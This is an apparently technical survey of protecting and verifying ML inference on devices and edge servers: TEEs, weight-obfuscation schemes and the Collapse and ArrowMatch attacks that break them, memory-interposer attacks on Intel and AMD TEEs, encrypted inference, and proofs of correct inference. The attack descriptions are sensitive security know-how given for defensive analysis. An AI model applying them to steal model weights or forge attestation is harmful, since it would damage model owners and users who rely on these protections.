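Across four models and three benchmarks, protection increased the average wait for the first token by 5 to 28 per cent and slowed later tokens by 1 to 5 per cent, compared with an unprotected model that also loads from storage for each request. Compared with an unprotected model that stays in memory all the time, the overhead on the first token was as much as 8.5-fold, though only 13 to 19 per cent for 512-token prompts. Other programs ran up to 6.7 per cent slower while the model was loading.

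These results show that TrustZone can protect a phone-sized model from the phone's operating system with reasonable overhead, at least on a development board. The operating system can still see how much memory each layer needs and how long each job takes, which may reveal the model's structure but not its weights. Developers also depend on phone makers, who normally decide which programs can run in TrustZone.

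The team did not try to stop physical attacks. Memory chips keep their contents briefly after losing power, especially when cold, so a phone's owner could chill them and read the unencrypted weights with other equipment. TrustZone also does nothing about electromagnetic emissions from the processor.

### Protecting only part of the model

Before TZ-LLM, most designs that used an ordinary accelerator for speed left part of the model outside the TEE. DarkneTZ (2020) ran the last layers of a vision model in TrustZone and the rest outside. The last layers often reveal the most about individual training examples, so hiding them makes membership inference harder. But a thief can still copy the exposed layers and train replacements for the hidden ones, most easily if the developer started from a public model.

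TEESlice avoids this problem by keeping everything that is private inside the TEE. The public model's weights stay outside, while small additional parts that the developer trains on private data run inside. *TZ-LLM* objects that developers have to modify their models and that some weights remain unprotected. Having to modify the model is a real obstacle for a company with a finished one, but the unprotected weights matter little if they were public anyway.

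Other schemes take a finished model and disguise its weights. The TEE gives the disguised weights to the accelerator for the heavy multiplication, then corrects the results. TransLinkGuard reorders the weights, and some others multiply them by secret numbers.

Suppose a layer's secret weights form two columns, (3, 4.1) and (5, 0.1). The TEE swaps the columns, then doubles the new first column and triples the second. The accelerator receives (10, 0.2) and (9, 12.3). For the input (1, 1), it sums each column and returns 10.2 and 21.3. The TEE divides these by 2 and 3 and swaps them back, which gives the correct results, 7.1 and 5.1.

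Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights much better. But the TEE would then have to calculate how those numbers changed the result, which takes as much multiplication as running the layer itself. Practical schemes therefore disguise the weights in ways the TEE can undo with little computation.

### Undoing the disguise with a public model

That simplicity helps an attacker who has the public model that the secret one was trained from, because further training usually changes the weights only slightly. In the example, the public model's columns might be (3, 4) and (5, 0).

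ArrowMatch, an attack published in 2025, treats each column as an arrow and compares its direction with those of the public columns. The disguised column (10, 0.2) points almost the same way as (5, 0), with a similarity of 0.9998 out of 1, while its similarity to (3, 4) is only 0.62. The attacker can therefore put the columns back in order. Shrinking each one to the length of its public counterpart gives about (2.95, 4.04) and (5.00, 0.10), very close to the secret weights. A little further training corrects much of the remaining error.

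The ArrowMatch paper also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the direction of each column by adding a different multiple of one secret vector. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that ArrowCloak's security rests partly on a claimed link to learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. But because all the columns share the same secret vector, if each column has 768 numbers, the defence disturbs only one of 768 independent directions and leaves the other 767 exposed. Two papers from 2026 broke ArrowCloak by exploiting this kind of structure.

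One was *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. The other was by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, who showed that the disguises in seven published schemes are all special cases of

*W̃* = (*W* + *S* + *L*) *D* Π.

Here *W* is the secret weights and *W̃* is what the accelerator receives. *S* changes a small number of individual weights, *L* adds multiples of a few shared vectors, *D* scales the columns and Π reorders them. The team's attack, Collapse, removes these layers of disguise in turn:

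1. Some TEEs change the disguise every few requests. The attacker records several disguised versions of the same layer and works out which columns correspond.
2. By comparing the versions, the attacker finds the shared vectors in *L* and removes their effect.
3. The attacker matches the columns to the public model's, corrects their lengths and replaces the weights that *S* appears to have changed with public ones. Brief training on examples collected by querying the model then improves the copy.

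Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on four models with 86 million to 1.5 billion weights, using tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

| What the attacker has | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Public model and a few training examples | 62.5% |
| The same, plus weights disguised by ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| The secret model's weights without any disguise | 91.1% |

ArrowCloak lowered the accuracy of the thief's copy by less than one percentage point. The team found similar results for the other four published schemes it tested. All the tasks were classification, so the tests did not measure how well a copied chatbot would write.

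The attack assumes that the thief controls the device's ordinary software, can identify the public model, and can collect examples amounting to at most one per cent of the original training data. If the disguise uses shared vectors that change, the thief also needs at least four versions of each layer. A patient phone owner could meet these conditions. A model trained from scratch would be safer because the thief would have no public version to use in the third step, but the first two steps would still work.

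Zhou and colleagues also designed a stronger disguise that mixes columns with one another and rows with one another. Against it, the copies Collapse produced had an average accuracy of 62.2 per cent, no better than copies made without the secret weights. But they did not adapt Collapse to the new disguise, and they do not claim that the disguise is secure in general. That caution is justified, since ArrowCloak lasted only about a year. Even the unadapted attack recovered some information in one test, where the copy reached 66.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.2 per cent without the secret weights.

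Disguises can also lose much of the speed they are meant to preserve. With the new disguise, a single block of BERT, a small language model, took 903 milliseconds to run in the team's prototype. The GPU computed for only about 5 milliseconds, while transferring data and undoing the disguise took about 760. The prototype used Python and a slow connection between its two halves, so a commercial version should be faster, but it would still have to move data in and out of the TEE for every layer.

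Neither ArrowMatch nor Collapse can work on weights that never leave the TEE. TZ-LLM keeps all of a model's weights there, and TEESlice keeps all those that were not already public.

### Attacking encrypted memory

Server TEEs encrypt their memory, so a thief who chilled the memory chips to read their contents would get only encrypted data. Researchers have instead used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and can record or alter the traffic.

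| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment cost | Memory type | Affected TEEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | About $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | 2025 | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

WireTap and TEE.fail read secrets by exploiting encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value. Suppose a program processes a secret key in pieces and, for each piece, writes one of four known entries to a fixed address. The attacker cannot decrypt the entries, but can learn in advance what each one looks like when encrypted, and then recover the key piece by piece by watching which one appears.

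In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this method to extract an attestation key from an Intel server that passed every check as fully up to date. With that key they could sign a report for any software on any machine. They forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still verified at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. A company following the seven steps would accept such a report and send the model's key to the attacker.

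Confidential GPUs are affected too, because they depend on the host processor. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation report from a different computer as their own. They then ran the software for a language-model service without TEE protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation.

Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, changes what the processor reads from memory. It uses an interposer that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. According to the test equipment maker Keysight (2025), the interposer grounds two of the memory's address lines so that two addresses lead to the same place. The attacker can then use one address to read or replace encrypted data that belongs to the other. The researchers used this to access SGX memory and to fake attestation on AMD machines.

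The newer DDR5 memory uses a different command format, which makes that trick impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the memory discard new data. The interposer causes an error in a write command and then blocks the warning the memory sends back. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, because server TEEs do not check that data is current.

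On Intel TDX, the team used this to stop the trusted firmware from clearing a table that controls access to memory. Data the attacker had left there earlier stayed in effect and gave the attacker's virtual machine access to the whole memory. The attacker could then switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its contents and restore it without leaving a trace. An optional TDX setting prevents this attack on other virtual machines, but the attacker can still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that earlier DDR5 attacks could only observe memory traffic and had to slow the memory down. The new device runs at full speed, so it is harder to notice.

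Intel and AMD do not plan to fix weaknesses of this kind in current chips. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected and repeats that its technology is not meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also said that an update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory.

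### Attacks that use only software

An edge server's operator may be able to break AMD SEV-SNP without an interposer. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack by someone who controls the server's ordinary software. When the server starts, a security processor sets up a table that records which virtual machine owns each part of the memory. The attacker redirects the processor's reads and writes to a device they control, so the start-up checks succeed but the real table is never protected. The attacker can then read or alter protected virtual machines and forge attestation reports.

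*SKYFALL* describes a different attack, in which privileged software extracts data from protected virtual machines by exploiting how AMD processors predict where data sits in their fastest cache. Intel's technology leaks too. The company's *TDXRay* (2026) announcement responds to a study in which a malicious host inferred private data from patterns of memory access. Intel argues that developers can prevent this by following its side-channel guidance, which leaves prevention to whoever writes the model-serving software.

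If a chip maker fixes such a flaw with new firmware, the model's owner can use attestation to refuse keys to machines that still run the old version. That check works only if an attacker cannot forge the attestation report.

### Why a roadside cabinet is harder to protect

An interposer attack requires physical access to the server and control of its ordinary software. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their device takes minutes to install and the rest of the attack happens in software. Intel's and AMD's position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where few people have both physical access and control of the software, and the operator may be able to identify an attacker from camera footage and entry logs.

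Assuming that attackers lack physical access is much less reasonable for a cabinet at the foot of a mast or a server in the back room of a shop. These sites are usually unattended, contractors may visit them alone, and the landlord may have a key. Even without any passwords, a burglar could take the server away, install other software on it and spend as long as needed attacking it.

An attacker can also forge attestation without visiting an edge site, by buying a server, extracting its attestation key, and using the key to pose as an edge site and request the model. The model's owner can prevent this by keeping a list of individual processors and releasing keys only to those, as long as every machine on the list remains in trustworthy hands. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are adopting such lists, or checks that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, but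 the data-centre checks don't help with a roadside server.

Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building physical protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. This should make the chip harder to probe, but would not by itself stop an interposer, which sits between the chip and the memory.

Operators can fit a switch that erases the keys when someone opens the cabinet, and use servers with soldered memory, which leaves no socket for an interposer. The model's owner can give each site a different key and revoke it when a server goes missing. A guarded regional data centre is safer for a model whose theft would be very costly, though each answer may take a few milliseconds longer to arrive.

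## Can inference run on encrypted data, and can its results be checked?

Inference can run on encrypted data, but the fastest systems take about ten seconds to process a tiny image and from half a minute to several minutes to generate each token of a language model's answer. Checking results takes less computation. A laptop can check the output of a public model with 400 billion weights at several tokens per second, and a full cryptographic proof for a 32-billion-weight model takes about a minute and a half. Adding noise to the features takes less computation than encryption but gives weaker privacy.

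### Computing on a hidden number

Take a layer with one weight, 3, and one input, 7, so the output should be 21.

Secure multi-party computation splits an input into shares and sends them to different parties. For example, a phone can use two servers to multiply its input, 7, by 3, with all arithmetic keeping only the last two digits. The phone picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 58, and sends it to server A. It sends 49 to server B, because 58 + 49 = 107, which becomes 7. Neither share alone reveals anything about the input, because each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99 whatever the input is. Each server multiplies its share by 3, so A gets 174, which becomes 74, and B gets 147, which becomes 47. The phone adds the two results to get 121, which becomes 21, the product of 7 and 3.

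Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. In a simplified version, the phone has a secret key, 5, and picks a random number, 412. It encrypts 7 as the pair

(412, 412 × 5 + 7 × 100 + 2) = (412, 2762),

where the 2 is a small random error. The server multiplies both numbers by 3 and returns (1236, 8286). The phone calculates 8286 − 1236 × 5 = 2106, divides by 100 and rounds to 21. Anyone could guess a key of 5, but real keys contain tens of thousands of numbers, and the random errors make the key very hard to work out.

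The error has grown from 2 to 6. If it reached 50, rounding would give the wrong answer. Before that happens, the server has to run bootstrapping, a slow procedure that allows further calculation without decrypting the data.

### Why ReLU and attention are expensive

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it depends on the sign of the input, which no single share reveals. With two-digit arithmetic, 93 can stand for −7. The shares of 7 were 58 and 49, and the shares of −7 could be 58 and 35. Server A holds 58 in both cases, so it can't tell 7 from −7. The servers therefore have to work out the sign together, which takes several rounds of messages.

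With homomorphic encryption, the server can only add and multiply, so developers replace ReLU with a polynomial. Between −1 and 1, a rough substitute is

0.09 + 0.5*x* + 0.47*x*².

For *x* = −0.5 this gives −0.04, close to the correct 0, but for *x* = −3 it gives about 2.8. Developers therefore have to know in advance how large the features can become. A more complicated polynomial covers a wider range but needs more multiplications and more bootstrapping. Pooling by taking the largest value has the same problem, so *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) uses averages instead for one of its models.

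Attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, multiplies features by other features. Both numbers are secret. If server A holds the shares *a*₁ and *b*₁ and server B holds *a*₂ and *b*₂, the product is

(*a*₁ + *a*₂)(*b*₁ + *b*₂) = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁.

Each server can calculate one of the first two terms on its own, but the last two combine numbers held by different servers, so the servers must exchange masked data. Softmax then turns the attention scores into proportions by dividing e^*x* for each score *x* by the sum of these exponentials over all scores. Exponentials and division both require polynomial approximations or further rounds of messages.

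### The fastest results

Image recognition on encrypted data has become much faster. *Pacifo* (2026) describes earlier systems that needed half an hour for one inference and a later one that needed about six minutes. *NPUFHE* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time to 9.87 seconds on one Ascend 910B4, a data-centre AI processor. But the model, ResNet-20, has only about 270,000 weights and sorts pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into ten categories.

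Average times per picture can be misleading for larger models. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) reports an average of 25.1 seconds per picture for ResNet-34, which has about 80 times as many weights. The pictures were processed 128 at a time, so a whole batch would have taken roughly 54 minutes.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B under encryption on a 128-token prompt in 366.4 seconds, using one H100 data-centre GPU. The polynomial approximations alone, without encryption, raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79. The paper gives no perplexity for the encrypted run, but three encrypted runs on one prompt all produced the expected next token.

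The other figures in the table are for models with 7 to 13 billion weights. They come from *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), an audit of 62 systems.

| System | Who computes | Time per token | Data exchanged per token | Transfer time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | One server | 366 seconds for the first | Only the encrypted input and result | Not reported |
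| NEXUS | One server with four GPUs | 52 seconds in batches of 32, about 28 minutes alone | Not reported | Not reported |
| PUMA | Three servers | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | 2.8 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | 7.5 minutes |
| SIGMA | Two parties with GPUs, plus a trusted dealer | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB | 16–25 minutes |

The systems in the table can't be reliably ranked, because Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs could be compared directly. SIGMA's times, for instance, exclude preparing and delivering its keys. Progress in model size has also stalled, and no conventional system has handled an ordinary model with more than 13 billion weights since 2024. In 55 of the 62 papers, the parties are assumed to be honest-but-curious.

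The operations that use the most resources in inference on encrypted data vary by system. Das and colleagues say that ReLU-like functions and softmax dominate, whereas matrix multiplication dominates ordinary inference. In Fan and colleagues' system, however, matrix multiplication and other linear work took 5.65 of the 11.12 seconds spent on a typical layer, and bootstrapping took 2.30 seconds.

### What this means for a radio link

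Sending one gigabyte at 100 megabits per second takes 80 seconds. At that rate, if a phone were one of BumbleBee's two parties, moving the data for a single token would take seven and a half minutes. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cuts communication by a factor of 1.4 to 30.4 compared with earlier systems of this mixed type. Even if the largest saving applied to BumbleBee, the transfer would take about 15 seconds per token.

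With three servers, the phone could upload shares of the prompt and let the servers exchange the remaining data over fibre. The user would have to trust the servers not to pool their shares, which is hard to justify if one mobile operator runs all three. SIGMA avoids some of the work by having a trusted dealer prepare 255 to 419 GB of keys for each query. At 100 megabits per second, delivering them would take 5.7 to 9.3 hours.

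Homomorphic encryption suits a radio link better because the phone can send its input and wait for the result. The phone must first send the server special keys for operations such as bootstrapping. In one of Ke and colleagues' configurations, these keys total about 11 GB, not counting the precomputed values that speed up their use. Uploading them would take about 15 minutes, but the phone would normally do this only once.

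Multi-party protocols also need many round trips. If the round trip to an edge server takes 10 milliseconds, 1,000 rounds add 10 seconds, even if each one carries little data.

iPhones already use homomorphic encryption, but for a much narrower task. Since iOS 18, released in 2024, Apple's Enhanced Visual Search has identified landmarks in photos. A model on the phone turns the relevant part of the picture into a short list of numbers and encrypts it. Apple's server compares the encrypted list with those of known landmarks and returns encrypted results. The neural network itself runs unencrypted on the phone.

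### Sending masked numbers to the server

If the model is public, a device can hide its input with less computation by adding a mask. To multiply the input 7 by 3, a phone adds the mask 50 and sends 57. The server returns 171, and the phone subtracts 3 × 50 = 150 to get 21. But applying a large layer to the mask takes as long as applying it to the input itself.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by combining about 150 precomputed pieces to make each mask and its correction. For a layer with 16,384 inputs and outputs, hiding the input and checking the result took the device 7.27 milliseconds, compared with 135 milliseconds for the multiplication. The device computes ReLU-like functions, softmax and attention itself, so *Maverick* doesn't need to approximate them with polynomials.

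The team tested the private version between fast GPUs in a data centre, and it would be much harder to use between a phone and a server. Qwen3-32B needs 257 multiplications per token, each with its own round trip, so round trips of 10 milliseconds would add about 2.6 seconds per token. Judging by the sizes of the model's layers, the phone and server would also exchange about 30 MB per token, which takes another 2.4 seconds at 100 megabits per second. Storage is another obstacle, since the table of precomputed corrections in the single-layer test had eight times as many entries as the layer had weights.

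None of these methods hides everything. Fan and colleagues treat the prompt's length and the running time as public. In their system and the masked one, the server also knows the weights. The user can read the answers, and could use them to train a model to imitate the original.

### What a dishonest server gains

Encryption alone does not ensure that the server runs the correct computation. An operator can save money by substituting a smaller model, which *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) gives as a reason to require proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to cheat, such as quantising more coarsely, skipping layers, shortening the conversation history or reusing an old answer to a similar question. A helper device in a chain could also skip its layers and pass on made-up features. Remote attestation offers some evidence that the correct computation was run, provided the hardware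 is sound.

### Repeating the work

The simplest check is to have three machines run the same inference and take the majority answer. This triples the computation, exposes the input to three machines, and fails if two of them collude.

Two machines are enough if at least one is honest and a trusted referee can settle disputes. Each machine stores a hash of the features after every layer. If their answers to a 64-layer calculation differ, the referee compares the hashes at the halfway point, then repeats this within the half that contains the first difference. After six comparisons, the referee has found the first disputed layer and recomputes only that one.

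Random spot checks take less work. If 5 per cent of a server's results are false, 60 independent checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 1 per cent are false, that chance falls to about 45 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes 299 checks. The server must not know which results the user will check. The user may also act on a false answer before a check finds it, so spot checks mainly deter operators that have something to lose if caught.

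### Coded computation

Liu and colleagues discuss coded computation as a protection for work spread over a wireless network. It adds related calculations whose results must agree, instead of repeating the same one. Suppose two halves of a layer have weights 3 and 2, and the input is 7. Four helpers do the following work:

| Helper | Weight | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 21 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 |
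| 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 35 |
| 4 | 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 49 |

If helper 2 returns 15, the results from helpers 1, 3 and 4 are still consistent with one another and show that the correct value is 14. Four half-sized jobs take twice the computation of doing the work once, compared with three times for majority voting. The user can also do without one slow or disconnected helper. But the relation between the results holds only for linear steps, so someone must combine them before each nonlinear step, such as ReLU.

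Merbaum and colleagues use a related idea to check a single server. Suppose a layer's weights are [[2, 1], [1, 1]], the input is (2, 1) and the server returns (5, 3). The device adds the first row to twice the second, which gives (4, 3). Applying this row to the input gives 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 11. Combining the server's results in the same way gives 5 + 2 × 3 = 11, so they pass. A false result of (5, 4) would give 13 and fail. The device picks the combination only after the server has committed to its answer, and precomputation keeps the amount of computation needed for the check low. In the single-layer tests, a wrong result had at most about one chance in a trillion of passing.

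In the version that checks results without hiding the prompt, a laptop with no separate graphics card received 7 to 15 tokens per second from Llama 4, a model with 400 billion weights. This is one of the most practical results for small devices, although the test used a one-gigabit connection and the method works only for models with public weights.

### Fingerprints of inner activations

A server can also send a short fingerprint of the features it computed. A checker with the same model runs the request again and tests whether its own features are close enough to match. Song points out that the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the random seed the server used to choose tokens, so an ordinary customer of a closed model, who has no access to what the owner keeps secret, can't run this check.

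*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks results without rerunning the whole model. The server commits to all the model's features, and the checker asks to see a random path through them, along with the weights on that path. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, the evidence was about 3.4 MB and checking it took 12.44 milliseconds. The method assumes that a different model would produce recognisably different features, which is a weaker basis than cryptography. Each check also reveals some of the weights.

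### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets someone check an entire calculation without repeating it. The server first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights as a hash fixes a file. The server then expresses every step of the model as equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) measured proofs for several Qwen models on one server graphics card. The table compares two of them with zkLLM and Anthropic's FlashProve.

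| Model | System | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | zkLLM | One inference | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Sable | 4,096 tokens, 16 of them generated | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | 18.8 seconds | No |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Sable | 4,096 tokens, 16 of them generated | 84.7 seconds | 106 MiB | 20.2 seconds | No |
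| Llama 4 | FlashProve | The next token after 1,024 | 58.8 seconds | 18.8 MB | About 21 seconds | Yes |

Solberg's proof for Qwen2.5-32B took about 50 times as long as the inference and cost about 6.4 cents in rented computing. Sending the proof at 100 megabits per second would take another 11 seconds, so it suits an auditor better than a phone user waiting for an answer. Solberg also warns that the system would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

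*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer's computation separately, so several machines can share the work. Its proofs are only about 6.9 KB per layer, but that figure is for narrow layers with at most 768 features.

Song reduces the work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. The default settings can miss cheating that affects less than half of the computation, but they still catch an operator that replaces the whole model. An operator could keep changing harmless details until the random choice missed its cheating. The strictest version therefore takes 105 samples from each of three groups, so that even 2⁶⁴ attempts would have only about a one in two trillion chance of success (2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵). Lowering the share of false work that can be missed to 10 per cent takes 691 samples per group and about 6.6 times as much proving work. A version with fewer samples still took 450 seconds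 to produce a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

### When honest machines disagree

Most of these checks have trouble with floating-point arithmetic, because different processors add numbers in different orders, so two honest machines can get different results. In 16-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so (2,048 + 1) + 1 rounds back to 2,048 at each step, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. A tiny difference can change an output token, and every later token may then change too.

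Solberg avoids the problem by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic with fixed rounding. The server must then use this less accurate version for its real answers. For Qwen2.5-32B, perplexity rose by 8.3 per cent, and the most likely next token differed from the original model's at 13.7 per cent of positions. The effect on tests was smaller. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 83.2 to 81.8 per cent.

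The alternative is to accept small differences. Song checks each sampled step against its own inputs, so rounding errors do not build up from layer to layer. In tests on about 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations, the check rejected no honest work. But a server can exploit the tolerance by ignoring earlier tokens that receive little attention. On a four-billion-weight model with 16,000 to 32,000 tokens of text, a server that knew which tokens to ignore could have skipped 34 to 55 per cent of the computation undetected. Checking one more intermediate value reduced this to between 19 and 37 per cent.

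### What the checks leave exposed

Checking a result does not hide the input. Only the masked version of Merbaum and colleagues' system does both.

| Method | Who sees the input | What else it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the work | Every machine | Collusion |
| Spot checks | The server and the checker | Rare cheating |
| Coded computation | Every helper, unless the user masks it | More false results than the code can correct |
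| Activation fingerprints | The server and the checker | The weights, or some of them, to the checker |
| Checked multiplication | The server, unless the user masks it | Nothing about the weights, which are already public |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The server | Usually the model's structure and size |

A valid proof may also fail to show that the provider ran the advertised model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that it shows only that some set of private weights produces the given output. Those weights could differ from the advertised ones and take much less compute to run. If the model is public, anyone can calculate the commitment from the published weights and compare it with the provider's. A customer using a closed model can confirm that the provider used the same weights each time, but needs an auditor with access to the weights to confirm that they belong to the advertised model.
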